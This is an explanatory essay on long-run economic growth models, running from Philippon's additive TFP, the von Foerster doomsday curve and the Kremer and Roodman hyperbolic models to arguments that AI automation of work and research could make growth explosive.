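Each year there is a small chance $p$ that a new general-purpose technology replaces the old slope $b_t$ with a new one. The new slope is a fraction $\xi$ of TFP at the time, with average $\bar{\xi}$. Growth is purely additive if $p$ is 0 and exponential if $p$ is 1. Philippon puts $p$ at about 0.5 to 1 per cent, which roughly matches three breaks in four centuries.

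Even in this model, TFP multiplies over many breaks, because each new slope builds on everything earlier technologies achieved. In the 2022 paper, the fraction $\xi$ also grows, from 0.35 per cent in 1650 to 0.8 per cent in 1830 and 3.3 per cent in the 1930s. Growth still accelerates over the centuries, but the model puts all of the acceleration in the breaks, which it treats as random.

Crawford finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but objects to the constant yearly chance of a break in Philippon's model. If growth speeds up over the long run, breaks should get larger and closer together, but a constant chance would not make the gaps shrink, and Philippon does not model the size of breaks. Crawford also wonders why computers have not caused a break, and whether they still might, since electricity took decades to cause one. Philippon suggests only that information technology may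 have offset the fading effect of electricity from the late 1980s. The record is too short to settle whether the gaps between breaks are shrinking. The first two were 180 and 100 years, which fits Crawford's expectation, but more than 90 years have passed since the last break.

Others doubt that TFP is the right thing to measure. In Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen says it may be a "meaning-poor residual". If more innovation is now built into new equipment, statisticians may count it as investment, and measured TFP would slow even though innovation had not. Philippon's best evidence against this is output per hour, which doesn't depend on how statisticians measure capital. His additive equation, combined with a forecast of capital, predicts output per hour from 1984 to 2019 better than an exponential one does.

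TFP grows in a straight line when its definition includes improvements in workers' education. When Philippon removes them, the annual gain seems to shrink over time, though not by a statistically significant amount. He could also get a straight line from the education-adjusted data by assuming that technology multiplies labour alone, rather than labour and capital together, and the data don't show which version is right.

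Cowen's other worry is that GDP in advanced economies appeared to grow exponentially, at least until recently. Even when TFP growth is additive, output per person rises by increasing amounts, because firms invest more as technology improves. If capital receives a third of income, output per person eventually rises with $A^{1.5}$, where $A$ is TFP. As TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per person goes from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2, but its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

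The 1930s break also helps to reconcile linear growth with America's steady 2 per cent growth rate. Growth that starts slowly, rises suddenly and then gradually fades can average out to a nearly constant rate over 130 years. Assuming a constant population, Philippon's additive forecast puts US GDP 59 per cent higher in 2060 than in 2020, whereas the exponential forecast has it doubling.

### What a break caused by AI would look like

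If the yearly chance of a break is constant, the chance of at least one break in any given decade is between 5 and 10 per cent, regardless of what happened in the previous decade. Ten ordinary years are therefore no evidence that AI won't cause the next break, and the long wait since the 1930s doesn't make one overdue.

A break on the scale of the 1930s would make growth much faster than it is today. US TFP now rises by about 0.7 per cent of its level each year, and if it kept rising by the same amount, it would take 140 years to double. After the break, it would rise each year by 3.3 per cent of today's level and double in 30 years. Once investment caught up, growth in output per person would reach roughly 5 per cent a year, then gradually slow because TFP would still be rising by a constant amount each year.

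That is far below 30 per cent a year, but only because the example repeats the last break. The fraction $\xi$ quadrupled between 1830 and the 1930s. If it quadrupled again, output per person could initially grow by nearly 20 per cent a year, and Philippon's formula sets no upper limit. But the formula does rule out growth that keeps speeding up between breaks.

Recognising a break would take time. Philippon estimates that a statistician using his method would not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850. Annual US figures are also very noisy. Their average random deviation since 1890 is 0.056, almost the same as the yearly gain since 1933. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that US TFP rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, but one weak year is very little evidence for or against a break.

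Philippon's case for linear growth also rests on a judgement about how inventions help one another. A microscope helps researchers find new medicines, but this makes growth exponential only if the medicines then help someone build better microscopes, and so on. He thinks computer chips may come close to such a loop, but he considers one all but impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution". If AI did create that loop across the economy, each gain would depend on the level already reached, and the additive equation would no longer apply.

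## The case for one continuous acceleration

Hanson and Philippon both attribute faster growth to rare breaks. Roodman and the researchers he builds on do not need such breaks, because in their account growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The best-known early version describes population rather than output, and its formula gives an infinite population in November 2026.

### A forecast for Friday the 13th

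Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals in a limited space compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, assumed the reverse for humans. People can communicate and therefore cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with natural hazards and grow faster. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula:

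$$N=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. As $t$ approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. That value of $t$ corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The formula typically differs from the population estimates by about 7 per cent, which is a good fit for rough figures covering two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years.

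They used the result to argue for birth control. They wrote that technology had always managed to feed a growing population, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

In early October 2026, with five weeks to go, the formula gives a world population of 1.7 trillion. The US Census Bureau's figure for July is 8.2 billion (Tulsa Today, *Today is World Population Day*, 2026), which the formula had reached by 2004. The Bureau puts the population at 8 billion in 2023 and 9 billion in 2039, which implies growth of between 0.7 and 0.8 per cent a year. It expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, while the United Nations forecasts a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s (Kurier, *Weltbevölkerung*, 2026).

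The formula did well for longer than this suggests. Until about 1993, its predictions were only slightly below the population figures that Roodman uses. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, also finds that population was still above the forecast in 1994, about halfway between the year the forecast was made and its doomsday date.

By then the growth rate had been too low for almost twenty years. In the late 1960s population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, while the formula implied only 1.7. The formula's rate then rose while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed in about 1974. Population was still so far above the formula's figure that it took all those years of slower growth to fall below it. Growth rates are therefore a better test of a curve like this than population size, because they show the failure much sooner.

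### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and colleagues had no economic model of why growth should rise with population. Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He also suspected that they meant their prediction of an infinite population as a joke.

His model starts with farmers on a fixed amount of land. If labour has a weight of two thirds in production, output is $Y=Ap^{2/3}$, where $A$ is the level of technology and $p$ is population. Output per person is then $A/p^{1/3}$. More people produce more in total but less each, because they share the same land.

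The model also assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that people have more surviving children whenever income is above a certain level. Population then grows until income falls back to that level. For income to stay constant, $p^{1/3}$ must rise in proportion to $A$, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

The other half of the model concerns ideas. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but everybody can use the idea of a plough. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. A population twice as large then finds twice as many ideas, and everyone benefits from all of them. This makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population:

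$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=gp \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{\dot p}{p}=3gp$$

The dots mean change per year, and $g$ is each person's research productivity. If population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. This ideas feedback loop produces a hyperbola without any new growth mode or general-purpose technology.

The loop can work even if ideas add to knowledge rather than multiply it, as Philippon argues. Kremer considers a version in which each invention raises technology by a fixed amount. Philippon's yearly gain is constant between breaks, but Kremer's rises with the number of inventors. The population growth rate is then proportional to $p^{2/3}$ rather than $p$, and population still becomes infinite at a finite date. So additive ideas rule out hyperbolic growth only if the number of people looking for ideas stops rising with output.

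### How well the loop fits the past

Kremer's figures run from one million BCE to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. A straight line fitted to the data passes close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires.

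The figures are poor, but random errors should weaken this relationship. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too high, so small populations appear to grow fast. Errors that are all in the same direction would be a bigger problem.

Two series that both rise over time often look related, so Kremer also uses a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut land bridges and separated several human populations. If the model is right, regions with more land, and so more people, should have developed faster. In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, technology was most advanced in the Old World, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or fire-making tools, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out about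 four thousand years after the sea cut them off.

Kremer then sets the strength of the feedback to match the Old World and uses the model to predict population density in each region.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
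| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order of technology. This gives the model some support, although the regions can differ in many ways besides size, such as the quality of their land. The model fits the quantities much less well. Its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density, and matching the Old World requires feedback more than six times as strong as in Kremer's world population data. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, including that the simple model may be wrong.

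China and India had huge populations but fell behind in modern times, which seems to contradict the model. Kremer replies that countries in contact with each other share ideas, so a region's own population should matter only if it is isolated. Otherwise, the relevant number is everyone whose ideas can reach it. Belgium, for example, is rich even though Belgians didn't invent most of what they use. Kremer also allows for richer people being better placed to do research. The model is about the world over centuries, and it doesn't imply that a country could speed up its growth by having more children.

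Even at the world level, the curve may not be entirely smooth. Kremer finds no break at 1800 in the full record, but finds one if he leaves out the years after 1960. He thinks research may have become more productive around the time of the Industrial Revolution.

### How falling birth rates cut the loop

For the loop to continue, people have to turn higher output into more children. Kremer's full model explains why they eventually stop.

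With a weight of two thirds on labour, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person constant. It can easily do so while technology improves by a hundredth of a per cent a year. But a larger population finds ideas faster, so technology improves faster too. Once technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population has to grow by 3 per cent to keep up. World population has never grown that fast over any sustained period, so income per person rises.

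As incomes rise, parents at first have more surviving children, but above a certain income they start to have fewer. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists. For example, parents with higher wages give up more pay when they spend time raising children, and they may prefer to educate a few children well. According to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites, the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

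People still find ideas after this point, but more output no longer produces more people to find them. What happens next depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Kremer adopts a formula from Charles Jones for the rate at which technology eventually grows:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\frac{\psi n}{1-\phi}$$

$n$ is the growth rate of population, $\psi$ is how strongly research output rises with the number of people, and $\phi$ is how much existing technology helps people discover more. The formula applies when $\phi$ is below 1, so a constant population improves technology by a smaller percentage each year. Kremer finds that $\phi=0.4$ and $\psi=1.2$ fit both the long record and a modern economy in which population grows by 1 per cent a year and technology by 2 per cent. With those values, technology grows twice as fast as population, and if population stops growing, the growth rate of technology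 gradually falls to zero.

If $\phi$ is exactly 1, a constant population produces steady growth instead. Acceleration stops in both cases, so the model that explains thousands of years of rising growth also implies that the acceleration ends when people get rich enough.

### Calculating the time left

A short calculation shows how far away infinity is on any hyperbolic curve. Suppose the growth rate of output $y$ is

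$$\frac{\dot y}{y}=sy^B$$

where $s$ and $B$ are positive constants. $B$ measures how strongly growth responds to size: if output rises by 1 per cent, the growth rate rises by $B$ per cent of itself. Now take $x=y^{-B}$, which falls to zero as output goes to infinity. Its rate of change is

$$\dot x=-By^{-B-1}\dot y=-By^{-B-1}\cdot sy^{1+B}=-sB$$

So $x$ falls by the same amount every year. The time it takes to reach zero is its current value divided by $sB$:

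$$T=\frac{y^{-B}}{sB}=\frac{1}{B\times sy^B}=\frac{1}{B\times\text{current growth rate}}$$

The hyperbolic economy in the first section had a $B$ of one half and grew by 2 per cent in its first year, which gives $1/(0.5\times0.02)=100$ years, as expected. For population, $B$ is about 1. At today's growth rate of roughly 0.8 per cent, population would reach infinity in around 120 years, so restarting Von Foerster's curve from current figures moves doomsday to the middle of the next century.

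The projected date of reaching infinity also moves later if growth doesn't speed up. If an economy grows by exactly 3 per cent every year and $B$ is 0.55, that date is always 61 years away.

### Roodman's version with random shocks

Real history doesn't follow a smooth curve. Plagues and wars set the economy back, and an important invention might have come a thousand years earlier or later. Roodman therefore adds random shocks:

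$$dY=\left(sY^{1+B}+\delta Y\right)dt+\sigma\sqrt{Y\cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

$Y$ is gross world product. The term with $s$ is the hyperbolic growth from the previous formula. The term with $\delta$ allows for constant decay, such as the loss of old knowledge, and turns out to be tiny. In the last term, $dW$ is a random push at each instant and $\sigma$ sets its size. The square root is there mainly to keep the equation solvable, and Roodman warns that it may misrepresent how random economic history has been.

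Solving the equation gives a range of probable outputs for each date, given the output at the date before. Roodman chooses the constants that make the historical record most probable, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He prefers one figure per decade after 1950, because short-term ups and downs in annual figures can hide the long-run trend. His estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the data clearly favour a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy over a constant one. In half of the model's possible futures from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047. The chance that it never does is about one in $10^{69}$, assuming the model is right.

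If Roodman uses annual figures after 1950, or starts the series a million years ago, the median date falls between 2041 and 2073. Changing the ancient figures has little effect. When he made the early estimates much lower or higher, with smaller changes for later dates, the median moved only to 2050 or 2043.

With a $B$ of 0.55 and 3 per cent growth, the formula for the time left gives about 61 years, so output should reach infinity in about 2080. To reach it in the 28 years from 2019 to 2047, the economy would already have to be growing by $1/(0.55\times28)$, or 6.5 per cent a year. The constants in Roodman's fit give a similar figure, 7.1 per cent at the output of 2019, and the random shocks account for most of the difference between the two figures. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9 per cent, so the forecast of 2047 starts from a growth rate more than twice the real one.

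The table applies the same constants to earlier periods, using the geometric mean of output at the start and end of each.

| Period | Growth on the fitted curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1990–2010 | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.5% | 3.5% |

Growth was ahead of the curve for 150 years and has been below it since about 1980. As with population, the early lead hides the later shortfall, because the level of output in 2019 was still roughly where the long-run curve puts it. (In Roodman's forecasts from earlier data only, the shortfall starts in 1960.)

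Under the model, chance could explain this shortfall only because the random shocks are so large. At 2019's level of output, they would typically move output by about 10 per cent in a year, whereas actual annual growth from 2000 to 2019 stayed between −0.7 and 5.8 per cent. With shocks that size, growing by 3.5 instead of 6.5 per cent a year for nine years is quite ordinary. Several such periods in a row are harder to attribute to chance. Roodman tests whether the model's errors are independent of one another, as they should be, and they clearly are not.

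The predicted date is also receding. When Roodman uses data only up to 2000, the median year is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moves it back sixteen years, to 2047, which is almost as much as steady growth would. His paper is dated June 2020, and the version he posted on arXiv in May 2026 still uses data ending in 2019.

The curve fits other series less well. For population, the median date for reaching infinity is 2175, because birth rates have fallen. For output per person, the fitted model is so unstable that more than half of its simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE reach infinity before 6600 BCE. Roodman didn't design the model for either series. But the poor fit for output per person suggests that the smooth curve for total output depends heavily on population growth, the part of the loop that has since weakened.

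### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that his model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up, since he does not expect output ever to become infinite. For instance, the model treats investment and invention as instantaneous, which may be reasonable when growth is 1 per cent a year but not when it is 1 per cent an hour. It also ignores how people would change their saving and spending in such an economy, and how the limited supply of energy from the sun and the earth's interior would constrain production.

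A limit on resources could make output collapse rather than level off gradually. Roodman simulates an economy in which production uses up natural resources that replenish slowly. As output takes off, resources collapse and output falls to zero. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, but he concludes that a system in which every input feeds every other tends to explode or implode, so people who expect another century of steady growth are probably too confident.

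He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In the simple formula, growth is constant only if $B$ is exactly zero. In a model with several inputs that all depend on output, steady growth needs a precise balance between the constants. The standard theory from the 1950s produces steady growth by assuming that technology and the labour force grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. The theory describes the record since 1820 well but doesn't explain why growth has been steady.

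Population growth might explain it, as in the formula that Kremer takes from Jones. Roodman objects that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed fairly steady. This is a real difficulty, but Kremer's point about Belgium applies here too. Americans use ideas from all over the world, so the American population is a poor measure of how many people are inventing things for them.

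Some argue that the curve ended in the twentieth century because people stopped having larger families as output rose. Roodman's own example of an economy with several inputs can be used to calculate how much this matters. Physical capital, education and population each have a weight of 0.3 in production, and land has the remaining 0.1. If everything except land grows with output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 10 per cent. If population no longer responds, the same improvement raises output by only about 2.6 per cent.

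That extra output pays for more research, but research may be getting harder. In Roodman's model, technology grows at a rate proportional to $A^{\phi-1}Y$, where a lower $\phi$ again means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When population responds to output, $Y$ eventually rises roughly as $A^{10}$, so growth accelerates if $\phi$ is above −9. Once population stops responding, $Y$ rises roughly as $A^{2.6}$, so $\phi$ must be above about −1.6 for growth to accelerate.

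The two estimates of $\phi$ in Roodman's paper are on opposite sides of that line. His fit to twelve thousand years of world output implies about 0.2, so growth should keep accelerating even with a constant population. American data on research from 1930 to 2015 imply about −3, in which case growth slows unless population grows for some other reason. The modern figure seems more relevant to the coming decades, because it measures research directly and the long-run fit has predicted too much growth since about 1980. However, the weights in the example are only illustrative, and the −3 depends on how one measures research effort.

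On this evidence, the feedback loop is a good explanation of why growth sped up over thousands of years, but 2047 is not a useful forecast. The argument for another acceleration is stronger if something other than people can do research and multiply as output grows. Davidson and others give AI that role.

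## The case that automation will make growth explosive

In Kremer's model, growth stops speeding up when richer parents stop having more children. AI could make it speed up again without any change in family size. If AI systems can do people's work, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more output and find more ideas. This is the central argument of Davidson's 2021 report, and it doesn't depend on reliable figures for the ancient world. Davidson also takes models economists designed to explain the steady growth of the last century and changes one assumption, so that machines can easily replace labour. Growth in those models then typically becomes explosive.

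Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, because a country can spend part of its output on building them. Labour in rich countries has not been accumulable since about 1880, so machines there run into diminishing returns. If capital has a weight of one third in production, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26 per cent, because there are no extra workers to run them. Doubling machines and workers together would double output, because the country could copy every factory, staff included. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles.

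Like Roodman, Davidson finds steady growth hard to explain. He is about 75 per cent confident in Charles Jones's explanation, in which a growing population supplies ever more researchers. Because population growth is slowing, this theory implies stagnation without advanced AI, but possibly explosive growth with it. Davidson considers both outcomes plausible.

The experts in the most comprehensive survey he could find disagreed. All of them thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention the longer-run acceleration in growth or advanced AI.

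### Machines that build machines

In the simplest case, machines can do everything that workers do, and output $Y$ is proportional to capital $K$:

$$Y=AK \qquad\qquad \frac{\dot K}{K}=sA-d$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that people save and invest, $d$ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and $A$ is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If that output is more machines, $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

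Suppose people save 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. American capital, with the help of American workers, produces about 0.3 times its own value in a year. If $A$ were also 0.3, the automated economy would grow by only 1 per cent a year. It would grow by 15 per cent if $A$ were 1, and by 30 per cent if $A$ were 1.75. So replacing workers is not enough for explosive growth, because the machines also have to be cheap compared with what they produce.

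If $A$ rises by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate climbs from 15 to 35 per cent in 35 years and keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek point out that labour's share of income would fall towards zero in such an economy, although wages could rise or fall.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate whether AI workers could be cheap enough. They hold technology constant and divide investment between AI workers and ordinary capital. Ignoring wear, they get a growth rate of

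$$g\approx 1262\times s\times c^{-0.7}$$

where $c$ is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. They assume that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ calculations a second and that AI software could be equally efficient. At 2023 chip prices, this gives a cost of about $15,000.

| Cost of one AI worker | Annual growth if people save 20% |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
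| $150,000 | 6% |

The last row applies if the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which is also within the range of published estimates. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would reduce the $15,000 to less than $1,000 within a decade.

Two omissions matter more. The calculation leaves out wear, although its chip price is based on three years of use. If a third of the AI workers wear out every year, growth falls from 30 per cent to about 12, even if no other capital wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that with wear of about 30 per cent a year, people would have to save 40 per cent of output, as some East Asian countries have done. They also leave out industrial robots, which cost around $100,000 each. Adding one for each AI worker would reduce growth from 30 to 7 per cent. The calculation is therefore better evidence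 for cheap office work than for an economy in which machines also build the factories.

Trammell and Korinek give another reason to expect full automation eventually. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount, and that this is too much for firms to buy one today. If wages keep rising, the robot will eventually become cheaper than hiring workers, even if it never improves.

### Ideas without more people

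Automated research adds a second loop. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in output pays for enough research to improve technology by $r$ per cent in the long run. It also pays for more of the accumulable inputs, which raise output by $\beta$ per cent. Growth speeds up if

$$r+\beta>1$$

because each 1 per cent rise in output then leads to a further rise of more than 1 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for $r$ in the American economy, where research has become steadily harder. Today only capital is accumulable, so $\beta$ is about a third and the sum is about 0.65. If machines can do all the work, $\beta$ is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.3. Explosive growth requires a $\beta$ of only 0.68, so some inputs can stay fixed.

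Trammell and Korinek treat automated production as a robust route to much faster growth, but they consider automating research alone uncertain. If people still have to produce the goods, the loop runs only through technology, and they find that $r$ then has to exceed 1 by itself. With an $r$ of one third, lasting growth still requires a growing population, and automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

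The one-off gain from automated research could still be very large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of people doing research today, and the number of virtual researchers the chips could run has been doubling roughly every ten months. With an $r$ of one third, a hundredfold increase in research would eventually make technology 4.6 times as productive, the same gain as about 150 years of growth at 1 per cent a year. Some of that research would probably go into automating production.

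AI systems that do research might also get better returns than human researchers do. A company can run many copies of its best system, whereas a country that wants more human researchers has to hire less able ones. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that $r$ is about three fifths after correcting for this decline in ability. Larger AI systems may also be able to combine more ideas at once than a human brain can.

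But some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If this is the main limit on research, adding researchers can only bring the growth rate closer to a ceiling. The usual estimates can't rule this out, because they measure the ratio between two effects, how much extra researchers help and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and both could be close to zero. Trammell and Korinek reply that larger and faster AI systems might raise the ceiling, but they regard the size of the increase as speculative. Profits could be another limit. If inventions come too quickly, each one is obsolete before it pays for itself, and companies invest less in research.

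Data may matter more than the number of researchers. AI companies made rapid progress by training their systems on the internet, and they may now need records of what people learn at work. If so, a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of new information. Useful research would grow with real economic activity rather than computing power, so the loop would also depend on output growing.

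### A surge from automating many tasks at once

Automation could also cause explosive growth for a limited time without any lasting feedback. This would be like the one-off jump in the first section, but much larger. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can do all but a fraction $f$ of tasks, in practically unlimited quantities. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is $\sigma$, which is below 1, output rises by a factor of

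$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and $\sigma$ is one half, output rises a hundredfold. Workers leave the automated tasks, so each remaining task gets ten times as much labour. The automated tasks also no longer limit output, which raises it by another factor of ten.

The growth rate depends on how quickly this happens. The last column shows how long the rise can take if growth is to average at least 30 per cent a year.

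| Tasks left to people | Elasticity | Rise in output | Longest time for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/2 | 100-fold | 18 years |
| 25% | 1/2 | 16-fold | 11 years |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32-fold | 13 years |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8-fold | 8 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the last row pessimistic, because estimates for the United States put the elasticity at 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. The formula uses the elasticity between tasks, which could be lower.

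Automation may well take longer than 18 years. Suppose it covers another 2.5 per cent of today's tasks each year for forty years, with an elasticity of one half. Output growth is then about 5 per cent in the first year and 11 per cent halfway through, and it passes 30 per cent once only a fifth of the tasks are left. The last tasks matter most because they are the weak links that limit total output. Growth could therefore start slowly and still become explosive, provided AI can eventually do those last tasks.

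Assuming unlimited AI work also makes the rise look too large. If AI adds only nine times as much work as people already do on each task, output can rise tenfold at most, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. They regard this as the weakest of their three arguments.

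### Research sectors that help one another

The estimate of 0.32 for $r$ is an average for the whole economy, but returns to research vary widely. Trammell and Korinek report that chip efficiency has improved about five times as fast as the number of chip researchers has grown, which suggests an $r$ of about 5 in that industry. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works, finds in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software has probably also improved faster than the number of people working on it has grown, which would put its $r$ above 1.

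*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such sectors in one model. Better chips and software let a company run more AI workers for the same money. Those workers can research chips, software or anything else. They can also produce ordinary goods, and part of the income pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

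The condition is easier to follow in a simplified version of the model. Suppose AI does a share $x$ of the tasks in every sector. If the number of AI workers rises by 1 per cent, every sector gets about $x$ per cent more work done. This leads to a further increase in AI workers, and growth is explosive if that increase is more than 1 per cent:

$$x\left(r_{\text{chips}}+r_{\text{software}}+1+\frac{r_{\text{other}}}{w}\right)>1$$

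The first two terms are improvements in chips and software. The 1 stands for extra goods, which pay for extra chips once other capital has caught up. The last term is technology in the rest of the economy. Dividing by the labour share $w$ accounts for the investment that follows when technology improves.

The bracket comes to about 8 if $r$ is 5 for chips, between 1 and 2 for software and one third for other technology, and the labour share is 0.6. Growth is then explosive if AI does more than 12 or 13 per cent of tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report almost the same threshold, 13 per cent, for the full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If AI does 8 per cent of tasks, the long-run growth rate doubles but stays constant.

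Chips make up about 60 per cent of the bracket. If the $r$ for chips were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be about a quarter of all tasks. The estimate of 5 assumes that chip makers gained nothing from research in other industries, so the true figure may be lower. In the full model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to make growth explosive as automating a task in goods production.

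These thresholds also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, so more AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. With a lower elasticity, extra AI workers would add less and less to output, and growth would slow again. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but then the speed of automation matters as well as the share.

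### What the six-year figure assumes

The best-known result from the 2026 paper assumes that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, output then reaches infinity within six years. The six years start when software research is fully automated, so the result is not a forecast for 2032.

In the simplified condition, the $r$ for software matters most. With 5 per cent automation, everything else contributes only about 0.33, so the $r$ for software has to be at least 0.67. A software $r$ above 1 would be enough on its own. But companies also increased their computing power enormously while making this progress in software. According to Davidson and colleagues, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If larger experiments produced much of the progress, adding researchers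 would achieve less than the estimates suggest.

The predicted explosion comes soon partly because the amount of AI work is already growing fast. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Together with the growth in computing power, this means that the effective amount of AI work has grown about tenfold a year. With a $B$ of 0.1, the previous section's formula for the time left gives more than 300 years to reach infinity for an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, but only about four years for something that grows tenfold a year.

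This comparison is rough, because AI work is not the same as output, and part of the growth in AI work comes from AI companies spending a larger share of the economy's income on chips. That share can't rise forever. Davidson and colleagues note that even in their model, output may take many decades to reach infinity if the feedback is only just strong enough. The simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks they consider important.

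The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether such a loop would lead to infinity. He argues that this is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Trammell and Korinek's economy with a steadily rising $A$ grows this way.

Ord also emphasises how long each round of the loop takes. Suppose AI systems design a better system, and training it takes at least a month however clever the designers are. At most 72 rounds then fit into six years. If each round improves the system by a finite amount, the result after six years is finite too. It could be infinite only if the rounds became shorter without limit. Growth could still be extraordinarily fast, but a formula that reaches infinity on a certain date is a poor guide to how capable the systems would be by then.

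Loops that include chips are less likely to stall, though they may take longer. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop alone would keep AI progress accelerating. It gives about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These are judgements, but the ranking fits Trammell and Korinek's finding that automated production is the more reliable source of acceleration.

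### Laws, energy and the time it takes to build

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections. They assume that AI can do most or all of people's work, and estimate the chance that the obstacle each objection describes would still prevent explosive growth this century.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are huge, and AI gets cheaper to develop | 10–33% |
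| Land, energy or capital is scarce | There is room to expand output about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | More than 30 or 40 years looks implausible | 10–33% |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | This would have to affect a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP figures have been small | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers can raise output without it | 1–10% |
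| People prefer human services | These would have to be a large share of the economy | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | The limits are too far away to matter this century | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of the weapons but did not stop it. Large data centres are easy to find, so governments could enforce limits for some time. But as software improves, developers need less computing power for the same result, so enforcement requires ever more surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England's attempts between the 1780s and 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

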